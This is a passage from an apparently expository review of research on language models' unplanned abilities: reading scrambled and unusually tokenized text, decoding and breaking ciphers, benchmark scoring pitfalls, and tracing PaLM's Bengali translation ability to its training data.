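| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |

Yu and colleagues observe that stronger models' scores generally drop less when the text is altered. Llama-3.1-70B fits this pattern poorly. It had the best score on plain problems and almost the worst on reversed ones, so the plain scores could not have predicted the reversed scores.

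GPT-4o's 68% on reversed text is remarkable given that GPT-3 failed to reverse single words. GPT-4o can probably read such text better than this score suggests, because it restored the reversed problems with 95.3% accuracy when Yu and colleagues asked it to do only that. Many of its wrong answers therefore seem to come from having to decode and calculate in the same task.

The effect of scrambling depends heavily on the task. On yes/no questions about a passage, GPT-4o scored 91.3% both with plain text and with all letters scrambled, and 92.7% with reversed words. Yu and colleagues call such improvements misleadingly optimistic, and the 1.4-point rise may well be noise. Answering a yes/no question also requires much less of the text than solving a maths problem, where one misread word can make the answer wrong.

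### Letters and context

People can also read words with jumbled inner letters, up to a point. An internet meme named this "typoglycemia" and exaggerated it, claiming that only the first and last letters matter. The outer letters do matter most, for both people and models. Cao and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, found that losing the first letter generally did more damage than losing the last.

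A reader could recognize a scrambled word from its letters or from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two cues in three Llama models. They scrambled the inner letters of one word to varying degrees and blanked out varying amounts of the sentence around it. Then they measured how closely the model's internal representation of the scrambled word matched that of the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

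With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the match was close to 1 by the model's last layer. With all of them scrambled, it was only about 0.5. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made almost no difference in either case. Wang and colleagues concluded that models rely on the form of the word and hardly use context, whereas people use context when the letters are not enough.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. All the test words had at least ten letters. "Relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship", so context could add very little. Llama models also process text from left to right, so words after the scrambled one could not affect the measurement. And a match between internal representations does not show that the model would answer a question correctly.

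Scrambling the inner letters of short words can make them ambiguous, as with "form" and "from". In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted such words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of text and speech. Of roughly 1.1 million distinct words (including items such as names and misspellings), only 1,372 become ambiguous when the first and last letters stay fixed. When every letter can move, 13,904 do, or 1.27% of the vocabulary. Sperduti and Moreo consider the small share of ambiguous words one reason scrambled English remains readable.

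The shares are different in running text because many of the ambiguous words are very common, such as "who", "how" and "with" (which has the same letters as "whit"). The 13,904 ambiguous words occur 2,567 times each on average, or about 36 million times in total, which is over a third of the corpus. For the milder scrambling, the same calculation gives only about 2.5%.

To restore harshly scrambled news almost perfectly, GPT-4 had to pick the right candidate for a large share of the words. Sometimes the more common word is probably right, as with "with" and "whit", but choosing between "who" and "how" takes context. Sperduti and Moreo found that context is usually enough. They hid the ambiguous word in each sentence and had BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, choose among the candidates, which it did correctly 97% of the time. However, the rest of each sentence was unscrambled, so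 BERT had an easier task than a model reading text with every word scrambled.

Without surrounding text, a scrambled word can have more than one correct solution. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own performance, includes a word-unscrambling task whose sample question asks for the English word behind "ormf". Both "form" and "from" fit, so a grader that accepts only one of them will fail a model that answers with the other.

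This kind of ambiguity explains little of GPT-3's 15% on anagrams, since the puzzles used longer words and kept the outer letters in place. The lack of a surrounding sentence may explain more. A later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, had a recovery rate of 82% on sentences scrambled in the same way. But that model had further training, and the recovery rate gives credit for partly restored words and for short words that scrambling left unchanged. Cao and colleagues regard unscrambling single words as closer to a word game than to reading. Low scores on it don't reliably predict how well a model will read scrambled passages.

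### Plain text in unusual tokens

Splitting text is a cleaner experiment than scrambling it because the wording and spelling of the question stay the same. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks on three small post-trained models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Their weights are public, so an experimenter can feed tokens in directly. Each model received the questions in the standard tokenization, in a random non-standard one, and as single characters.

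The program creates random tokenizations only by dividing standard tokens into smaller pieces. To make every possible division of a token equally likely, it first counts W(i), the number of ways to divide the rest of the token from each position i. From position i, it picks a next piece ending at position j with probability W(j)/W(i). The product of these probabilities is 1/W(0) for every division, because the intermediate counts cancel.

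If all the pieces of the token "cat" are in the vocabulary, there are four ways to divide it: cat, ca·t, c·at and c·a·t. Two of these have "c" as the first piece, so the program picks "c" half the time, then "a" or "at" with equal probability. Each division comes up a quarter of the time. If the program chose among the three possible first pieces with equal probability, it would leave "cat" whole a third of the time.

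Zheng and colleagues report the results as retention, the score on altered input divided by the score on standard input. These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order as they do by their ordinary scores. The more finely Zheng and colleagues cut the text, the worse the models did. The result also held for Qwen in Chinese, where splitting the text into single characters lowered its scores by 2 to 4 points on two benchmarks.

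The models read split text surprisingly well, given that the tokenizer never produces such input. Of the abilities in this section, this one seems most likely to be both unplanned and unseen.

### Correcting retention for guesswork

Eleven of the 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice, and on these the averages overstate what the models kept. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, OLMo scored 77.0% with standard tokens and 32.4% with single characters, which is 42% retention. But a model that could not read the questions would get about 25% by guessing, which would count as 32% retention.

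Subtracting the 25% from both scores, as Cao and colleagues did with their measured baseline, gives a very different figure:

(32.4 − 25) / (77.0 − 25) = 7.4 / 52 ≈ 14%

| Model | Standard tokens | Single characters | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.4 | 83.8 | 97% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 53.8 | 71% | 56% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.0 | 32.4 | 42% | 14% |

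The correction barely changes Qwen's result, so the main finding holds for the strongest model, but it turns OLMo's result from a partial success into near failure. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, Qwen scored 46.0% with standard tokens and 43.0% with single characters. The average counts this as 93% retention, but that figure is meaningless because both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

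Lucky guesses are much rarer on the benchmarks with free-form answers. Average retention on these with single characters was 92.7% for Qwen, 82.7% for Llama and 65.4% for OLMo, each slightly better than on multiple choice. OLMo still solved 38.1% of grade-school maths problems, down from 73.9%, which it could not have done without reading them. Illegible text alone therefore cannot explain its near-failure on ARC-Challenge.

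Zheng and colleagues suggest that the answer format partly explains the results. The models always wrote their answers in standard tokens, even when the question was split into characters. A model writing a longer answer soon has some of its own text in standard tokens to build on, but in the multiple-choice tests it had to answer immediately, without any explanation.

### Tasks that improved

Unusual tokens raised the score on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected the make-up of the text to matter, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them.

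| Task | Standard tokens | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The first three used single characters, but for arithmetic Zheng and colleagues changed only where the digits were grouped. Llama's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Starting from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, as commas would. The last token then always stands for units, the one before it for thousands, and so on, however long the number is. This change nearly doubled the score without further training, so the standard test had measured only about half of what the same model could do.

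Splitting text into characters does not help with every task that involves spelling. CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, tests how well models manipulate letters, words and sentences, and splitting the text lowered Llama's score from 68.0 to 52.7. The four tasks show that standard tokens sometimes hurt performance, but experimenters have to test each task to find out when.

### Why base models write nonsense

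The results so far are from post-trained models. Zheng and colleagues also gave everyday requests, split into characters, to the base versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, and the replies were close to gibberish. One base model began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in a base model's replies were among the 10,000 most common English words.

The OLMo and Tülu model families include public versions from each stage of post-training, so Zheng and colleagues could see when this improved. Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning. They then repeated that stage on a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, changing one feature at a time. The spelling score is again the share of common words in the replies.

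- With ordinary fine-tuning, the spelling score was 0.79.
- Training the model to predict the instruction as well as the reply, as in pre-training, left the ability intact.
- So did replacing the special chat markers with the plain labels "Question:" and "Answer:".
- Removing all markers between instruction and reply brought the score down to 0.07.
- Keeping the markers but replacing each instruction with the opening of the reply itself gave 0.18.

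The fine-tuned model needed both a visible boundary and an exchange in which one party asks and another answers. The training data for this experiment contained no text split into characters.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each kind of model handles apparent spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style, so if the text seems full of errors, more errors are a sensible prediction. A post-trained model has learned to answer in good English however the user writes.

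Two further tests support this. In the first, the models had to repeat a single word given in characters. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%, so the base model could read the words. In the second, the models saw a correctly spelled word in characters and a misspelled word in standard tokens, and had to identify the misspelled one. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the post-trained model 55.8%.

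Zheng and colleagues attribute both figures to guessing. But a model guessing on 500 words would rarely score as high as 55.8%, so the post-trained model may have been slightly able to tell the difference. Their explanation is still good despite this small flaw, and it mainly suggests that fine-tuning added little to the models' ability to read split text. The base model already had most of that ability, but anyone who judged the model by its replies would have missed it.

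### Languages other than English

Almost all of this evidence is in English, which has more whole-word tokens than most languages. In July 2026 Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages, using six benchmarks and three post-trained models. The table shows the average drop in score relative to standard tokens.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 41% |
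| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 21% |

Llama's performance fell about twice as much as it had in Zheng and colleagues' English tests. The benchmarks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but English was also among the more stable languages within the new study, with smaller losses than Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Four of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Ghosh and Jyothi did not subtract the chance score, so the real losses are larger than those in the table.

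Languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces were more sensitive to further changes. Ghosh and Jyothi left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's standard tokenization of them is already close to single characters. To test whether longer inputs explained the loss, they used only non-standard tokenizations within 5% of the standard length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters in itself.

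Larger models held up somewhat better. On a reading test, the loss from random tokenization was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. None of these studies tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones, so how well those would handle split text is unknown.

Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to remove this weakness by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on English science questions, with each question in up to 30 different tokenizations. They describe this as an effective remedy. Accuracy rose in all languages, from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard tokens and from 66.0% to 69.2% with single characters. But the gap between the two was 12.3 points before the training and 12.6 points after it, so the model had become better at science questions while remaining as sensitive to tokenization as before.

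## Experiments with ciphers and unusual encodings

Unlike scrambling and splitting, ciphers and encodings replace a text's letters, so a reader needs a rule to recover the original. Experimenters can therefore test three separate skills. For example, "Znal unaqf znxr yvtug jbex" is the proverb "Many hands make light work" with each letter shifted by 13 places. A model recognises the code if it can identify it as a shift cipher. It decodes the message if it can apply the rule when told the shift. It breaks the cipher if it recovers the proverb without being told the shift.

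Breaking a shift cipher is easy because there are only 25 shifts to try. If every letter can stand for any other, there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and a codebreaker has to rely on clues such as which symbols are most common.

Many tests mix these skills. A model given a coded text and told to "decrypt this" scores zero whether it fails to recognise the cipher, misapplies the rule, or has no key.

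### Shift ciphers with a stated rule

The best-known decoding experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that models trained to predict web text should do best at tasks common on the web and at producing likely sentences. Shift ciphers test this well because the rule is equally simple for every shift.

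In one example, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it perfectly when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, the coded sentence began "Iqxx, uf ime zaf". Decoding it means counting back 12 places from each letter, and going round to the end of the alphabet where necessary:

| Coded letter | I | q | x | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (a = 0) | 8 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
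| Minus 12 | −4, so 22 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Decoded letter | W | e | l | l |

GPT-4 had the right instruction but answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the correct lengths, and "not" is correct. But "Iqxx" ends in a double letter and "Wait" doesn't, so no shift could turn one into the other. GPT-4 seems to have picked up the sentence's rough structure and filled in plausible words.

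A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web than a shift of 12, because people use it in forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported results for all 25 shifts in the journal version of the paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The three most common shifts in a large collection of web text were 13, 1 (the simplest example) and 3 (the one Julius Caesar used). GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the messages with these shifts and under 3% with each of the other 22. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned something closer to the general rule.

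GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the hidden sentence was, even when the shift was always 13. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", substituted odd words to make them less likely, and then shuffled the words to get strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

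Bayes' rule explains why this could happen:

P(text | code) ∝ P(code | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability of a hidden text given the coded message. For an exact decoder, P(code | text) is zero for every text except the right one, so P(text), the probability of the text in ordinary writing, makes no difference. If a model can't decode a few letters reliably, several candidates remain, and P(text) then favours the most ordinary one. GPT-4's errors fit this account. It turned "their names were chanted" into "their names were changed", and when it could decode little of a message with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be".

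GPT-4 was worse at writing the cipher than at reading it. With a shift of 13, it correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. Yet it had restored thoroughly scrambled news almost perfectly (by a less strict measure), so skill with one kind of altered text is a poor predictor of skill with another.

These results come from simple prompts. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some messages are harder than others for these models. They found that step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy substantially, but the pattern remained. The task is much easier for a model that can run code, because a short program decodes every shift equally well.

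In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. With less likely sentences, o1 was less accurate on a shift of 12 than on the more common shift of 13. With likely sentences, it did about equally well on both because it was already close to the maximum score, so a test using only those sentences could suggest that it had learned the general rule. Even on those sentences, it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the shift of 12.

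### Nine ciphers without labels

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encoded 501 texts in nine ways and asked models to name the method and restore the text, so the models had to recognise each cipher before they could decode it. For six of the nine methods, the table gives the percentage of texts that each of three models restored exactly without examples in the prompt. It also shows how many times more tokens the coded text takes than the original.

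| Method | Token growth | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 2.5 | 98 | 66 | 41 |
| Morse code | 6.9 | 96 | 81 | 42 |
| Atbash | 2.4 | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Vigenère | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rail fence | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bacon | 7.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Atbash reverses the alphabet, so "a" becomes "z". Rail fence places the letters in a zigzag across several rows and then joins the rows end to end. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount that varies with a keyword. With the keyword "key", "all" becomes "kpj", so the two l's become different letters.

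The Bacon cipher replaces each letter with five As and Bs, which work like binary digits, so "new" becomes ABBAB AABAA BABBA. It has no key, and a child could decode it with a table, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored none of the texts. Its answers averaged 0.20 on a similarity scale where completely wrong answers get about 0.19. GPT-4o's answers on Atbash averaged 0.51, so it could read part of many texts that it failed to restore exactly.

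The Bacon cipher increases the number of tokens nearly eightfold, but this can't be the whole explanation because Morse code increases it almost as much. Maskey and colleagues think the difference is that Morse is common in training data and Bacon is rare. That fits the results on shift ciphers, but they couldn't check it without access to the models' training data. Another possible reason is that Morse code marks where each letter ends, while the benchmark's sample of Bacon is an unbroken string of As and Bs, so a tokenizer can easily cut across the groups of five that stand for letters.

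The test also limited each reply to 1,536 tokens. The restored text needs only about 96, but a model that worked through a long Bacon message group by group could run out of tokens. Adding one example of each method to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on Caesar from 66% to 90% but barely changed its score on Bacon. With the same examples and limit, the reasoning model o4-mini restored 88% of the Atbash texts and none of the Bacon texts.

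A near-zero score doesn't always reveal a weakness in the models. One of the other three methods is AES, a modern standard, with a random 128-bit key, which no one can be expected to break from one message. The benchmark also rates its RSA cipher as hard, but this is a toy version that encrypts one character at a time and uses the number 3233 (53 × 61), where real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long. The sample message starts "2159 2170 1313 1992", which is "The" and a space, and every later "e" is 1313 again. A codebreaker could treat this as an ordinary letter substitution, so the models' near-zero scores on RSA do reveal a weakness.

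Recognising the method was much easier than decoding the text. GPT-4o named the right method for 38% of texts and restored 18%. With examples in the prompt, these figures rose to 68% and 22%, so the examples mostly taught it what each method looks like. A model can sometimes name a cipher without reading the message. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark on identifying modern ciphers, summarises models' answers in a pilot as a rule that a file size divisible by 16 bytes means AES. One part of the benchmark applies this rule instead of running a model, so its scores there don't measure model performance.

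### Learning a code from examples

If a model sees a few plain texts next to their coded versions, it can try to work out the rule for itself. This is harder than decoding with a stated rule and easier than breaking a cipher from coded text alone. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, gave models three such pairs and then a new message in the same cipher. The messages were 262 invented private records, such as a person's date of birth and passport number, and Li and colleagues encrypted each in nine ways. These are the scores of the two best models on some of the ciphers, in per cent:

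| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 83 | 60 |
| Atbash | 75 | 79 |
| Whole text reversed | 64 | 15 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7 | 32 |
| Two letters for each one (DualAvgCode) | 5 | 50 |
| Vigenère | 2 | 7 |
| Average of all nine | 45 | 41 |

The two models have similar averages but were good at different ciphers. Li and colleagues based DualAvgCode on an example that OpenAI had published to demonstrate o1, which may help explain o1's lead on that cipher. Familiarity with the example can't have been enough, though, because the smaller o1-mini scored only 3%.

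The low scores for swapped characters are surprising because the swapped text ("ePet raw" for "Peter was") is much closer to the original than the scrambled news that GPT-4 could restore. But a model could score low even if it understood the rule and got only one or two characters wrong, because the grader accepted only an exact copy. Context also doesn't help a model restore a passport number. The messages averaged 134 characters, so a model that got each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would restore only 0.99¹³⁴ of them perfectly, or about 26%.

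In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens (mostly words or parts of words) instead of letters to test whether models can learn a code from their prompt. In the reversible version, "love" might become "today" every time. In the irreversible version, it became a different random token each time, so there was no code to learn. Because both versions replaced the same tokens, the difference in score measures how much the model gained from the fixed code.

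With 20 examples of Amazon reviews marked positive or negative, the base model Llama-3.1-8B classified 64.7% of new reviews correctly in the irreversible version and 72.3% in the reversible one. With 50 examples, the scores were 72.5% and 82.6%. Across four base models and four tasks, the reversible version with 20 examples gave the higher score in 13 of 16 comparisons, by at most 9.5 points. The reversible version's advantage was no larger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama or a Llama with post-training than for the 8-billion-parameter base model.

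The models clearly used the fixed code, but they may not have decoded it. If "love" always becomes "today", the examples will contain many positive reviews with the word "today". A model can learn that "today" indicates a positive review without connecting it to "love". Fang and colleagues made this shortcut easier by choosing examples that contained the replaced words of the test review. They also looked inside the models for signs of decoding and found only weak ones.

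### Instructions in unfamiliar symbols

All the codes so far are either well known or come with examples. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025) tests encodings that hardly anyone would use. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, and the paper replaces each letter of a short English instruction with a symbol whose bytes end in that letter's code. The result looks like a meaningless string of obscure characters.

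Erziev tested 14 models on an instruction to say "abracadabra", written in up to 4,342 encodings. Each encoded instruction was given once by itself and once with the plain English word "decipher" in front. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 encodings without "decipher". Each model got only one try per version, so the models may be able to read more encodings than the test found.

| Model | Encodings understood unaided | Shared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
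|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 301 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | 177 | 128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 93 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 65 |

Even closely related models understood different encodings. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read 49 that the generally stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not. Only six encodings were readable to both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Erziev tested some models on only part of the set, so the models' totals are not strictly comparable, but a tester couldn't use one model's results to predict another's.

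It is less clear how well the models could read these encodings. "Abracadabra" is a famous word with an unusual pattern of repeated letters, and the encodings preserve that pattern by always replacing a letter with the same symbol. A model might guess the word from the pattern alone, much as GPT-4 guessed at likely sentences in shift ciphers. A random sentence would have tested reading better.

Erziev suspects that the tokenizer, which splits rare symbols into smaller pieces, plays a part. The model might learn to ignore the pieces that stay the same throughout the message and treat the rest as a simple cipher, as it does with letters separated by exclamation marks. Erziev calls this "pure speculation", since companies keep the weights, and sometimes the tokenizers, of the best-performing models secret.

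*Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (Shih, Lin and Hsieh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five puzzles from linguistics competitions for students. All three models were almost perfect on a puzzle in Malayalam, a major language of southern India, when the puzzle used the normal characters. When numbered placeholders replaced the characters, GPT-4o could no longer apply the grammar rules the puzzle supplied. Claude still did very well if it was also given a picture of the characters.

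The models had probably relied on knowing Malayalam instead of solving the puzzle. They mostly failed with Meroitic, an ancient script from what is now Sudan, however the text was presented. But Claude's best result was 6 out of 12 on a matching task. If the task was to pair 12 items one to one, guessing would give one correct answer on average, so Claude had worked out part of the puzzle.

### Breaking an unknown substitution

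*ALICE* (September 2025), a paper on a specialised neural network for solving cryptograms, included two failures by GPT-5 on these puzzles. In one, the model dropped a letter from a word to make its answer fit. In the other, it thought for longer and gave no answer. A more systematic test soon had a similar result.

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn a new language from their prompt. They created "new" languages by replacing every letter of a real language with another, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. The method works only if the model can't undo the substitution, so they tested GPT-5.1 on 150 texts in disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and translate it into English. They also gave it translated example sentences and the meanings of individual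 words.

GPT-5.1 failed at every step. It usually guessed that the hidden language was English, even when it was French. For instance, "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" becomes "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ", where the accents and the apostrophe after a single letter strongly suggest French. Its deciphered texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. Its English translations scored 36 on a scale that measures overlap with the correct translation, compared with 61 for the undisguised languages. Even that score depended on the word meanings and examples in the prompt, since without them the translations were unrelated to the text.

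The successes with historical ciphers, such as the Napoleonic letter of 1809, came half a year later. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra worked from a blurry reproduction in a French Army journal of 1969, so it had to make out the symbols before it could break the code. The two tasks differ in almost every respect:

| | Disguised languages | Letter of 1809 |
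|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Hidden language | One of five, presented as a new language | Very likely French, given the sender and recipient |
| Coded text | A paragraph, a few examples and a word list | Two dozen lines |
| Effort | Default settings | Six hours |
| Evidence | 150 texts | One success |

GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model, but it also had more information and far more time to test its guesses, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. To find out, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra the disguised languages, or give GPT-5.1 the letter and six hours. Bafna and colleagues claimed only that GPT-5.1 could not do such work under the conditions of their study. They wrote that models might manage it with training, more text, more specific instructions or a better set-up.

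In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen writes that models do best on historical problems that experts have already identified, where the data is digitised, custom-written code can help and anyone can tell whether a solution is right. These conditions help to explain the successes, since an old cipher on a public list meets all of them. A paragraph in an apparently new language also has a checkable solution, but a model that mistakes it for disguised English will not find it.

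GPT-6 Astra still fails at many puzzles that involve codes. *Visual Cipher Bench* (November 2026) has 40 long puzzles that models must solve from images. GPT-6 Astra had the best score but solved only 26.7%. It scored 80% on puzzles about moving and simulating objects in space, while no model scored above 13.3% in any of the other three categories. The failures may have more to do with vision and long chains of reasoning than with ciphers. The effort setting made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5.5 solved nothing at its lowest setting and 21.7% at its second highest.

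### Attacks on modern ciphers

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., July 2026) has the most thorough measurements so far of how well models break ciphers, and it tests them on modern ciphers rather than historical ones designed for pen and paper. Most of its 191 tasks come from public competitions in which NIST chose new cryptographic standards. Acting as an agent, the model reads the source code of a cipher or similar scheme, looks for a weakness and writes a program to exploit it. A checker then runs the program against fresh secret keys, so the model gets no credit for a lucky guess or a plausible explanation.

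The skill is quite different from reading coded text. The model is given the full method and must find a flaw in its design, and it can use a computer for the calculations. Five models attempted the 49 schemes for which researchers already knew a practical attack. The weakest, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, broke 32, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. When a model failed, it had usually found the right kind of weakness but used up its budget before turning it into a working program, so a larger budget might have raised the scores.

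The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Some of these breaks exploited gaps in the designers' specifications, and others exploited newly discovered weaknesses in the designs themselves. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the full secret key of a scheme called SpoC. Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported this attack before.

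Published attacks on the 49 broken schemes could easily have been in the training data, so Fluri and colleagues read the records of the successful attempts to check whether the models had just reproduced memorized attacks. In many cases, the model had found a different weakness from the published one or a new variant of the known attack, which is hard to explain by memorization alone.

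## Tracing abilities to training data and model internals

The steps a model writes out can suggest whether it is repeating something from its training data, but searching the data is a more direct check. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for translation, which was also the subject of the best-known dispute about an ability that models weren't trained for.

### The dispute over Bengali

In *Sundar Pichai on stage at I/O 2022* (Pichai, 2022), Google's chief executive presented the company's new model, PaLM, to developers. The demonstration began with two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in Bengali and English. PaLM then answered new questions in Bengali, including one about popular pizza toppings in New York. Pichai said that PaLM had not been trained on Bengali sentences paired with English translations, and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate.

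The claim had grown by April 2023, when the American television programme 60 Minutes reported on Google. The narrator said that a Google program adapted by itself after someone prompted it in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know" (transcript, CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, 2023). James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that with very little prompting the model "can now translate all of Bengali".

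Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM had trained on Bengali. BuzzFeed News traced her figure to Google's paper, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share comes to about 200 million tokens (The Daily Beast gives roughly 194 million). Google answered that it had never denied this, and that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or to answer questions.

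The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The broadcast implied that the training data contained no Bengali, which was false. Google replied that translation was unplanned, which may well be true and is consistent with Mitchell's figure. Pichai made a more specific claim in 2022, that the data contained no Bengali sentences with English translations. Only someone with access to the data could check this claim.

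### Accidental translations in PaLM's data

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), published a month after the broadcast, reported such a search. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, divided PaLM's training data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each a whole document or part of one. A program labelled the language of every token and picked out the 1.4% of passages that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of another language.

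Text in two languages is not necessarily a translation, so the researchers read 100 of the English-French passages themselves. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a French quotation with an English paraphrase. In 24, the two languages appeared in unrelated text on the same web page. Another 21 only cited names or titles in the original language, and 10 contained conversations in which people switched languages. The remaining five were errors by the program.

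Briakou and colleagues used a second program to count translations automatically. It turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences in different languages whose vectors were close together. They found at least one such pair in 0.34% of passages. They put the total at over 30 million pairs, although their counts for individual languages add up to about 28 million. They found pairs for all 44 languages they examined, from 5,333 for Gujarati to 6.6 million for French.

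Bengali had 43,046 translation pairs. The software probably works less well in Bengali than in French, so some of these may be false matches, but Pichai's statement would be true only if all of them were. The French pairs, at least, were good. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

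The search also showed how to get better translations from PaLM. Researchers usually labelled the two texts in a prompt with English names such as "French:", but translations in the training data often had labels in the language itself, such as "Français:". Switching to these labels raised PaLM's average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short runs of characters. Much of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often. When asked for Bengali, it wrote Bengali 66.5% of the time with the English labels and 99.5% with the Bengali ones.

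With five examples in the prompt, PaLM always wrote Bengali and scored 47.2, up from 27.8 without examples. Manyika was right that a little prompting helped a great deal, but a score of 47.2 falls well short of "all of Bengali". The examples helped PaLM use what it had already learned from its training data.

### Removing the translations

Finding translations in the data does not prove that PaLM needed them. To test whether it did, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, leaving out one kind of text at a time and replacing it with other text to keep the total the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

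| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages in two languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but training without them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or about 8%. With five examples in the prompt, it lost 3 points, so it still made some use of the translations.

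Even the 8-billion-parameter model trained on "English only" could translate to some extent, partly because language detectors make mistakes and some foreign text stayed in the training data, as it had with GPT-2. The model could also use similarities between languages, since it could translate only those written in the Latin alphabet.

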